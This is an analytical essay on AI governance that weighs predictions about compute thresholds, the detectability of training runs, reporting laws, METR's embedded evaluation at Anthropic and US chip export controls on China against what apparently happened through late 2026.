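The same process both spreads and concentrates the ability to build advanced AI. Better methods make any given capability cheaper, and the leading developers use those methods too, on much larger budgets. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train today. If the compute needed to match it falls by a factor of 2.8 a year, roughly the pace from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, matching it would cost about $180 million after one year, $64 million after two and $23 million after three. Over the same period the leaders keep raising their spending, which at Anthropic has been growing fourfold a year. The number of developers who can afford today's capability therefore rises quickly, while the number who can afford the newest may not rise at all.

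Followers also save money by copying. They can read published research, hire staff from leading developers, and train a model on the answers of a better one. In an early example from Sernau's memo, Vicuna's developers spent $300 to train a refined version of LLaMA on conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted online.

People who have never trained a model can now run advanced ones on their own computers. In 2023, Simon Willison thought that running a model as good as GPT-4 would take a server with one or more graphics processors costing over $40,000 each. By December 2024, he was running such a model on a laptop bought in 2023. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year of their release.

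Andreessen's claim has partly held up, because knowledge of how to build AI did spread, as did many models that would have led the world two years earlier. His further claim, that only a tyranny could have prevented this, has not been tested. It also assumes that every computer matters equally, although only a few companies train the newest models, and their chips are physically concentrated and hard to get.

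Who a rule would have to cover therefore depends on its purpose. A rule meant to permanently keep a given capability from everyone would have to cover more developers every year, and eventually people with ordinary computers. A rule meant to slow the newest models would have to cover perhaps ten companies, most of them in the United States and China. It would have to cover followers as well as leaders, because on nearly all of these estimates the followers would otherwise catch up within about a year. A rule could also aim only to give defenders time to prepare. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. On its figures, that period was four to seven months in mid-2026.

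## Can outsiders see who is training powerful models?

Outsiders can name the ten or so companies that a rule on the newest models would have to cover, and they can find most of the big data centres. But they usually can't tell what a company is training at a given moment, or how much compute it is using, unless the company says so. Hinton's claim that companies and countries could work on AI in secret has so far held up better for training runs than for the identities of the companies behind them.

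### Predictions about secrecy, licences and thresholds

The lawyer Matthew Scherer raised the problem early. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) described AI research as "discreet, diffuse, discrete, and opaque", meaning that developers need little visible infrastructure, can work on one component from distant places, can design components without coordinating, and can keep the inner workings secret. Scherer still proposed regulating AI indirectly, through rules on who pays when a system causes harm.

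In 2023 the debate turned to licensing, the idea that only approved companies should build the most capable models. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that year in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that governments could not enforce such a rule and that it would help the companies already in front. These two objections are in tension, as Howard's were, although a badly enforced licence could burden small law-abiding firms and still fail to stop firms that ignore it. According to the R Street Institute's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI*, Adam Thierer of the institute, a free-market think tank, said that stopping unlicensed developers from training frontier systems would take "Orwellian" surveillance, and he doubted that China would follow the same rules.

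Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that the compute thresholds governments had just adopted would probably fail to reduce risk, because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Others were more hopeful. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, recommended reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight. Together, these would let officials check companies' claims without drastically expanding the government's own capacity.

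### How big is a large training run?

The answer depends largely on whether a dangerous training run is too big to hide. A run at the American threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, running for 90 days. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. If they do useful work at 40% of full speed, one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 operations in 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the cluster would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 average American homes.

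Better methods shrink this quickly. The estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite, a two- to sixfold gain in efficiency a year, gives these requirements for the same capability:

| | Methods improve twofold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts | 32,000 chips, 45 megawatts |
| After one year | 16,000 chips, 23 megawatts | 5,400 chips, 7.5 megawatts |
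| After two years | 8,000 chips, 11 megawatts | 900 chips, 1.3 megawatts |

At eight chips to a server, 900 chips would fill just over a hundred servers, which would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. A developer willing to wait could use fewer chips, because half as many can do the same work in twice the time. Work that would otherwise take 5,400 chips could be done with 1,800 over nine months. The drawback is that everyone else's models would improve in the meantime.

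The bottom right corner of the table probably overstates what someone training a model in secret could achieve. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each input improves efficiency 1.1 times at 10^20 operations and 4 times at 10^25. Some of the gains developers measured on their biggest models would therefore be smaller for a run of 900 chips. A follower also has to know the methods, which the leading companies now mostly keep secret.

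Scherer's prediction has been partly borne out. He was wrong about infrastructure at the frontier, where developers have needed some of the largest computing sites ever built. But his description becomes more accurate every year for capabilities that were at the frontier two or three years ago. Thierer's prediction has not been tested, because no government has tried to stop unlicensed training. He appears to have been wrong about the newest models, since monitoring a few dozen enormous sites is closer to ordinary industrial inspection than to Orwellian surveillance. Monitoring everyone who owns 900 chips would be much closer to what he feared.

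### What can be counted from outside

Outsiders can learn a lot about data centers without anyone's permission, as Epoch AI has shown with its Frontier Data Centers project, which combines satellite images with building permits and company announcements. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment has to sit outside the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch's analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to calculate how much power the chips can draw. They can then easily estimate the number of chips.

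Finding out who uses the chips is harder, because a photograph of a cloud company's data centre doesn't show which customers are using it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers five developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. It estimates the compute each one uses rather than owns, because some rent most of their capacity from other companies.

The estimates are better when companies disclose more. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch converted OpenAI's published power capacity into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. It also knew a lot about xAI's Colossus sites. It was less certain about Anthropic's total, which it put at probably over a million.

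These totals give little information about training. A 10^26 run on 32,000 chips would occupy less than 2% of OpenAI's capacity, so satellite images would look the same whether OpenAI was doing fifty such runs at once or none. Epoch AI also found that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total. The rest presumably goes mostly to smaller developers, open-weight models and AI for images or biology, but it is large enough to include a run that nobody has announced. Counting chips can show that a company or country lacks the means for a large run, but it can't rule out a run by one that has the means.

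Two outside estimates of the computing power used to train Anthropic's models were too high, and both were corrected using information from the company. In early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model. Anthropic told him that it was not, and that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (reproduced in Willison 2025). Vladimir Nesov, who posts detailed estimates of training runs on LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 50,000 chips. He halved that figure in a December 2026 reply to backslashN, after Anthropic had said more about its compute.

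Developers can also keep whole models hidden. A progress chart that Anthropic published on 4 December 2026 included three internal models it had not released, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The November model scored well above the best model Anthropic sells.

None of this refutes Hinton's claim about secrecy, which has not been tested. By 6 December 2026 there was no publicly known case of outsiders discovering a large training run that its developer had tried to conceal. Perhaps nobody had concealed one, since companies have usually been keen to publicize their work, or perhaps somebody had done so without being discovered.

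### Laws that made developers report

A government does not have to rely on satellites if it can order companies to report what they are doing. The United States was the first to do this, with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planning to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power.

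By the end of January 2024 the White House said it was using these powers. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The following month xAI released Grok 3, probably the first public model above the reporting threshold. Outside estimates put its training well above 10^26 operations. The duty to report had lapsed just as it was starting to matter, and Congress has not replaced it.

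The European Union's AI Act still requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will. This duty began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models itself and impose fines. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to its list if the model is capable enough. The act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based, so it may not cover a model that a company trains and uses only internally, outside Europe.

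California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which the European rules may not cover. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither state requires developers to report the start of a training run.

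The claim that governments would never know who was training powerful models has proved partly right. One set of officials now receives legally required notices that should cover the leading companies selling in Europe, but these notices rely on the developers' own figures.

Licensing differs because it requires the power to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that it could not work has not been tested, because neither the US government nor the EU has required a licence to train a model. China comes closest, having required companies since August 2023 to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many generative AI services to the public. These rules restrict what reaches Chinese users but do not restrict training.

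### When the best models fall below the threshold

All these rules assume that a powerful model needs a lot of compute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10^26 operations, which undermines that assumption. The figure includes the later stage of training, according to the discussion under backslashN's post.

On the same day, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, said that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs could miss capable models if used on its own, according to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules. Anthropic backed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's bill, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might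 burden Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the recommendation more credible than usual for a company asking for regulation, although outsiders can't check whether Anthropic is more efficient.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would only delay the problem. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If they become only twice as efficient each year, the same drop will take about three years and four months. After that, developers could train a model with that capability without reaching the lower threshold.

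A fixed line also has the opposite problem, because companies spend more on training each year and ordinary models begin to cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. It finds that a moving line, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would catch a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. That would spare regulators many notices about mediocre models. It would not help much with the Anthropic problem, though, because an unusually efficient developer could use far less computation than a competitor and still have the better model.

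Hooker's prediction has held for the American threshold, which at first covered no model on the market and about three years later missed some of the best ones. Europe's threshold still seems to cover most of the best models. It is harder to say whether the thresholds also failed to reduce risk, which was her larger point, because the federal 10^26 requirement was in force only briefly.

Compute still matters. Nesov guesses that one of the 2026 models, Claude Fable 5.0, may have needed 3 × 10^26 operations. If methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26, or 32,000 chips for 90 days. A cluster that size is very visible. Another commenter on the same page concluded, more pessimistically, that secret projects are easier than the designers of one proposed international plan had assumed, so any pause under it could not last as long. Both can be right,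 because the newest capabilities still need large sites but can move to small ones sooner than people thought.

In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as a better measure for regulators than compute. Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text before its later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought this much better than compute alone, because a large part of the recent speed-up seems to come from using compute more efficiently. But loss doesn't reflect whatever the later training adds. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, around 0.90, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.88,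 but scored only 137. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which scored higher.

A direct test of capability avoids this, but someone has to run it on models that the public can't use. Kaplan therefore wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and confirm the numbers.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Before METR moved into Anthropic, it had been reviewing the company's reports on the risks of its own models. Those early reviews show that reading what a company hands over is useful but limited. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. The staff survey central to Anthropic's case had too few respondents, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR reached the same conclusion only because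 it had other evidence, including its own tests. A later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it redacted nothing.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff were getting employee-like access, as its chief executive had promised in September as part of a plan to pace frontier AI development. The company explained that some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders should see it and report their reasoned conclusions. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received company hardware and desks, and Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk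 analysis. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

METR's first assessment under this arrangement appeared on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

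Their main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is large:

- On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, scores since October 2025 grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
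- Including other developers' models brought the figure down to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores or because it tunes its models less to the tests.

METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. It was more confident that the speed-up had not come from faster growth in training compute. An outsider counting chips and megawatts would therefore have noticed nothing unusual while the company's rate of progress doubled.

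Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Its redactions covered most of METR's best evidence and included estimates of algorithmic progress, which a regulator would need to decide how fast to lower a compute threshold. Anthropic told METR that the information could speed up other developers. This is plausible, and it creates a problem because the most useful evidence about a race is also the most useful to the competing developers. METR could still disclose that the redactions had happened and how much its findings depended on them.

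Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report revealed details missing from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

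Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned examination of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety. This division is one of three measurements that Anthropic itself proposes to give the public. An independent check of it would have been the closest an outsider has come so far to confirming what a leading developer was doing with its chips. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions.

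Elected politicians were given no more access than the public. On 27 November Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White conceded that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

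Stanford HAI's prediction that outside audits would let officials verify what companies say has not been tested, because its proposal included government oversight and there was none at Anthropic. The company invited the evaluators in, decided what they could publish, and turned down the legislators who asked to see the rest.

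## Did export controls hold China back?

Reporting rules let governments monitor AI development. US export controls on chips, in place since October 2022, go further by limiting a rival's computing power without its consent. They have severely cut China's supply of compute, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were only about six to nine months behind the best American ones. Forecasts about China's chips have therefore held up differently from forecasts about its AI.

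### How the controls work

The Biden administration announced the controls on 7 October 2022. That month Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described them in *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* (2022) as four chokeholds. Each one blocks a way round the one before:

1. Nobody may sell China the most powerful AI chips without a licence, and officials told sellers to expect a refusal.
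2. Foreign factories may not make advanced AI chips to Chinese designs. The rule reaches them because they all depend on American tools and software, which they could lose if they disobeyed.
3. Suppliers may not sell Chinese factories the American equipment for making advanced chips.
4. Suppliers may not sell Chinese equipment makers the American components they would need to build that equipment themselves.

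A chip needed an export licence if it could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The link-speed condition spared chips for games consoles, since only chips that work together in large numbers need such fast links. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, easily avoided the limit by slowing the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 gigabytes a second. It left their processing power unchanged and sold them in China as the A800 and H800.

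### What people expected

Allen wrote that the United States was strangling large parts of China's technology industry "with an intent to kill". The administration planned to keep the limit on chips sold to China fixed while chips elsewhere improved, so China would fall further behind the United States and its allies each year.

That sentence describes what the administration wanted, but Allen also made his own forecasts. He called the equipment rules a devastating blow to China's makers of advanced chips. He thought the rules would be especially hard to evade, and that few other Chinese factories would soon join those of SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, and the memory maker YMTC. He also warned that Chinese companies might smuggle in chips through their foreign subsidiaries, that allies might not join in, and that the agency enforcing the rules had too little money. CSIS's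 *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* warned that losing American chips could put China's whole future as an AI superpower in jeopardy.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, expected the opposite. In May 2023 he told the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023). According to the South China Morning Post, he also pointed to China's many chip start-ups and said "you can't underestimate them". Huang had a lot to lose from the controls because Nvidia then had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, by one estimate that Allen cites.

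Within a year of the controls taking effect, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that it was "abundantly clear that the export controls are failing" (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, 12 September 2023). Huawei had just released a phone with a chip that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. (The number is a label for transistor density, and smaller is denser.) The controls aimed to stop SMIC from making chips on any process better than about 16 nanometres. According to Patel and colleagues, equipment makers were selling SMIC tools for older kinds of chip, and SMIC was using them for the new kind.

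But they thought control was possible. They listed more than a dozen further restrictions and said the United States and its allies could still stop China's chip industry "in its tracks". They objected to where Washington had set the limits and how badly it enforced them.

### Four years of tightening and loosening

Five weeks later, on 17 October 2023, the United States dropped the link-speed test and began judging chips by their processing power and their processing power per unit of area, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. In *All In*, Goujon and Kleinhans (2023) called the United States the "de facto regulator of the global semiconductor industry". The Netherlands and Japan, allies whose help Allen had wanted, worked with Washington to restrict sales of chip-making equipment, according to the American Action Forum. Nvidia responded to the new rules with the H20, a weaker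 chip that complied with them.

In December 2024 the administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Patel and colleagues had pointed out 15 months earlier that its export was unrestricted. By the time the rule took effect, Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, which Epoch AI considers enough for one to two million Huawei AI chips.

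The most ambitious rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy, never took effect. The Biden administration issued this "diffusion" rule in its last week, in January 2025. The Trump administration moved to revoke it that May, just before companies had to comply, as Fortune (2025) reported.

President Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration blocked the H20, and Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune. In July the administration reversed that decision. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended in July. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's raw processing power, in return for 25% of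 the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if China bought three million H200s, it would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

By late 2026 Washington was tightening the controls again. In November the Commerce Department closed a gap that had let Chinese companies use American chips remotely in overseas data centres. That month Nvidia's board also dismissed Huang, then reinstated him 11 days later. According to *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary first published by Fortune, the board said it had heard from senior levels of the US government, and Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should return. In early December the Washington Sun reported that Congress was considering stricter chip controls as part of its annual defence bill. On 2 December Rhodium Group, in *Recursive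 Self-Denial* (2026), described a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them firmly, but thought that something in between was more likely.

Allen's fixed limit therefore lasted one year. Every forecast about the controls is harder to judge because it assumed a policy that did not stay in place.

### Chips denied and chips smuggled

Nobody has published a count of the chips that Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. The best indirect sign is Nvidia's share of the Chinese market. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen from almost 95% to 50% (Macao News (2025)), and in October that it had reached zero (Fortune). The Chinese government caused part of the drop from 50% to zero.

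Domestic chips have not filled the gap. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Huawei has large, government-backed export ambitions, so it would be unlikely to do this if its Chinese customers had enough chips.

Smuggling made up some of the shortfall. The commentary on Nvidia puts the value of restricted chips that reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military at $10 billion. Huang testified to Congress in December that Nvidia had broken no trade laws. At about $30,000 each, $10 billion would buy about 330,000 Nvidia H100s. At $40,000 each, it would buy 250,000 newer B300s, which have the same processing power as about 625,000 H100s. Smugglers charge a premium, so the true numbers are probably lower.

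Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia 23 million. The smuggled chips would equal 40% to 70% of Huawei's output for the year, but less than 3% of Nvidia's. Smuggling therefore matters a lot to Chinese developers but hardly changes the balance of computing power between China and the United States.

Huawei also depends on foreign parts. Its leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, used processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, about a third of them with foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

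### The gap in computing power

The size of the gap depends heavily on what people count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of data centres of all kinds. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes Epoch AI's estimate of each country's share of the world's AI compute. The writer Dan Wang gives a ratio for total compute in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026). *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) compares two large sites, and *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two chip companies.

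| What they compared | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre power for all uses, 2026 | 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 2.3 times |
| Share of world AI compute, 2025 | 15% | 70% | About 5 times |
| Total AI compute, November 2026 | – | – | About 7 times |
| Huawei's Horinger site and SpaceX's Colossus 2, November 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million | About 14 times |
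| Output of Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 23 million | About 25 times |

China has buildings and electricity but lacks chips. The gap in new chips is wider than the gap in total compute because Chinese developers still use Nvidia chips they bought before the rules tightened, or smuggled. As those wear out, the gap in total compute should widen unless China finds another source of chips. The last row exaggerates the national gap somewhat, since Nvidia sells worldwide and Huawei isn't China's only chip maker.

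Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Using their usual satellite method, its analysts found four buildings with enough cooling to house AI chips and saw signs of operation at three, such as moving fans and water vapour above a cooling tower. They inferred the probable chip types from Huawei's sales figures. Their central estimate of the campus's computing power is 7% of Colossus 2's, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites they examined probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents there by early 2028.

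A site with 7% of the leader's capacity can still train a powerful model. On the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10^26 operations (32,000 H100s for 90 days), Horinger would take about five weeks and Colossus 2 two and a half days. Horinger would take longer in practice because Huawei's software is weaker. Chinese developers can therefore still train at the American reporting threshold, but the shortage limits how many such runs they can do, how many experiments they can try first and how many customers they can serve afterwards.

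Estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of two or more. In testimony to Congress in June 2026, published by the Hudson Institute, former US official David Feith said Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States that year. At Epoch's conversion rate between chips, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch's estimate of 880,000. By both estimates, Huawei makes a small fraction of what Nvidia does.

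Epoch expects that fraction to stay small. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output would be about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's chips are also falling further behind Nvidia's. Nvidia's B300 has about seven times the raw processing power of Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch expects that ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027. One reason is that SMIC cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, so it fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with TSMC's 224 million.

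### The gap in model quality

China trails the United States by much less in models than in chips. Wang puts the American lead in models at six to nine months. In April 2026 Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House of Representatives committee that China's top models trailed by "several months or more". In November Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. But CEPA, a think tank, wrote in August that Chinese and American models were "closing in on parity", and Everlyn and colleagues placed China at the frontier. The tests of open-weight models described earlier are better evidence than general impressions. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and the tests found lags of several months.

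The gap between Chinese and American models doesn't seem to have widened under the controls. DeepSeek-V3 came 21 months after GPT-4, while in June 2026 GLM-5.2 trailed a comparable OpenAI model by only six months. This comparison slightly overstates China's progress, because GPT-4 was so far ahead of all its rivals and other Chinese models had probably caught up with it a few months before DeepSeek-V3.

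A simple calculation shows why this is surprising. Suppose American developers have seven times as much compute as Chinese developers, everyone knows the same methods, and each country puts the same share of its compute into its best model. China would match an American model once better methods had cut the compute needed to train that model sevenfold. This would take 13 months if efficiency improved sixfold a year, and almost three years if it improved twofold a year. The lag in late 2026 is six to nine months, shorter than either estimate.

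Some of the assumptions must therefore be wrong. American companies spend much of their compute on customers and experiments, and Kaplan's figures suggest that a leading model needs only a fairly small part of it. Chinese developers can also copy others' work, though copying won't help them take the lead. This may be why a large compute gap has kept China behind, but not far behind.

### Did the controls build China's chip industry?

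Huang has gone further since 2023. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" that gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up, according to Semafor. If he is right, the prediction that control would backfire came true, because the policy helped the companies it was meant to slow.

The argument had been around since September 2022, and Allen set it out fairly. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and their own chips stayed worse because they had too few customers to pay for improvements. A ban on Nvidia's chips would give them those customers. Allen thought this reasoning was sound, but that the other three chokeholds would stop Chinese companies from making the chips their new customers wanted.

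There is now good evidence for the first half of the argument. Epoch estimates Huawei's output of AI chips at 800,000 in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. Chinese developers who would once have bought Nvidia's chips are learning to use Huawei's, and Epoch describes how this could reinforce itself, as demanding customers expose faults in Huawei's software, Huawei fixes them, and the better software attracts more customers. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the news site TechNode. That is a large change from DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, which failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers.

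The evidence is thinner for training, which is harder than running a finished model. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as only beginning to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. In July, James (2026) reported in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had finished a data center that runs only on Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. That part is probably small, because at Horinger's ratio of power to chips, a full gigawatt would need about 660,000 chips, more than two-fifths of the chips Huawei will make this year.

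The first argument against Huang is that Huawei was already a very good chip designer in 2018, four years before the October 2022 rules. Late that year only Apple and Huawei sold phones with 7-nanometre processors, according to CSIS, and TSMC made the processors for both companies. Huawei also released the first version of its AI software in 2018. Washington did push Huawei towards Chinese factories, but that began with the 2019 sanctions.

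Huawei also already sells every AI chip it can make. Its output is limited by shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing capacity, which come largely from the controls, so more demand can't raise output much. More demand can still attract investment and improve the software, which would matter more once the memory shortage eases.

The export controls seem to have helped Chinese chip factories find customers while leaving Chinese chip designers with worse chips. Without the controls, Huawei would probably still order its processors from TSMC, as it did for the 910C when it could, and they would be better than the ones SMIC makes. SMIC and China's memory makers would have fewer orders and less state support. Chinese AI developers almost certainly have less computing power than they would have had without the controls, since Nvidia would have sold them far more than Huawei can make.

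Huang's 2023 forecast has partly come true. China has built its own AI chips in large numbers, and important models now run on them. But it has not built a replacement for Nvidia's chips, and according to Epoch's projections, it won't by 2030. Huang gave no deadline, so the rest could still come true.

### How SemiAnalysis and Allen did

Patel and colleagues made their headline claim in the present tense, but they also gave several forecasts with dates:

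| Forecast of September 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Several Chinese firms will be able to train models better than GPT-4 in 2024 | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others ranked above the original GPT-4 by the end of 2024 | Borne out |
| China will have over a million Nvidia chips as good as the A100 or better by the end of 2024 | Nvidia doesn't publish Chinese unit sales, and its main chip there in 2024, the H20, has about half the A100's processing power but faster memory | Not tested, for want of a count |
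| Chinese firms will make A100-class chips in volume on SMIC's 7-nanometre process within two years | Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, many of them better than an A100, but its leading model used TSMC dies | Partly borne out |
| Huawei and SMIC will have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026 if the restrictions don't change | SMIC reached 113 million transistors per square millimetre, short of the 130 million that the forecasters had in mind, and the restrictions did change | Not tested |

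They were right about the models but overestimated chip production. They calculated that a single SMIC plant could make enough processors for ten million H100-class chips a year, even if half were faulty. Huawei will make 1.5 million weaker chips in 2026, mainly because of the limited supply of memory, which the processors need to work. No rule restricted that memory in September 2023, as they had pointed out.

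The claim in "US Sanctions Have Failed" was partly right. The October 2022 rules had many loopholes, as Washington in effect admitted by closing several of them. But the title is easily read as saying that export controls could not work, which the forecasters had not claimed and which would have been wrong about the hardware.

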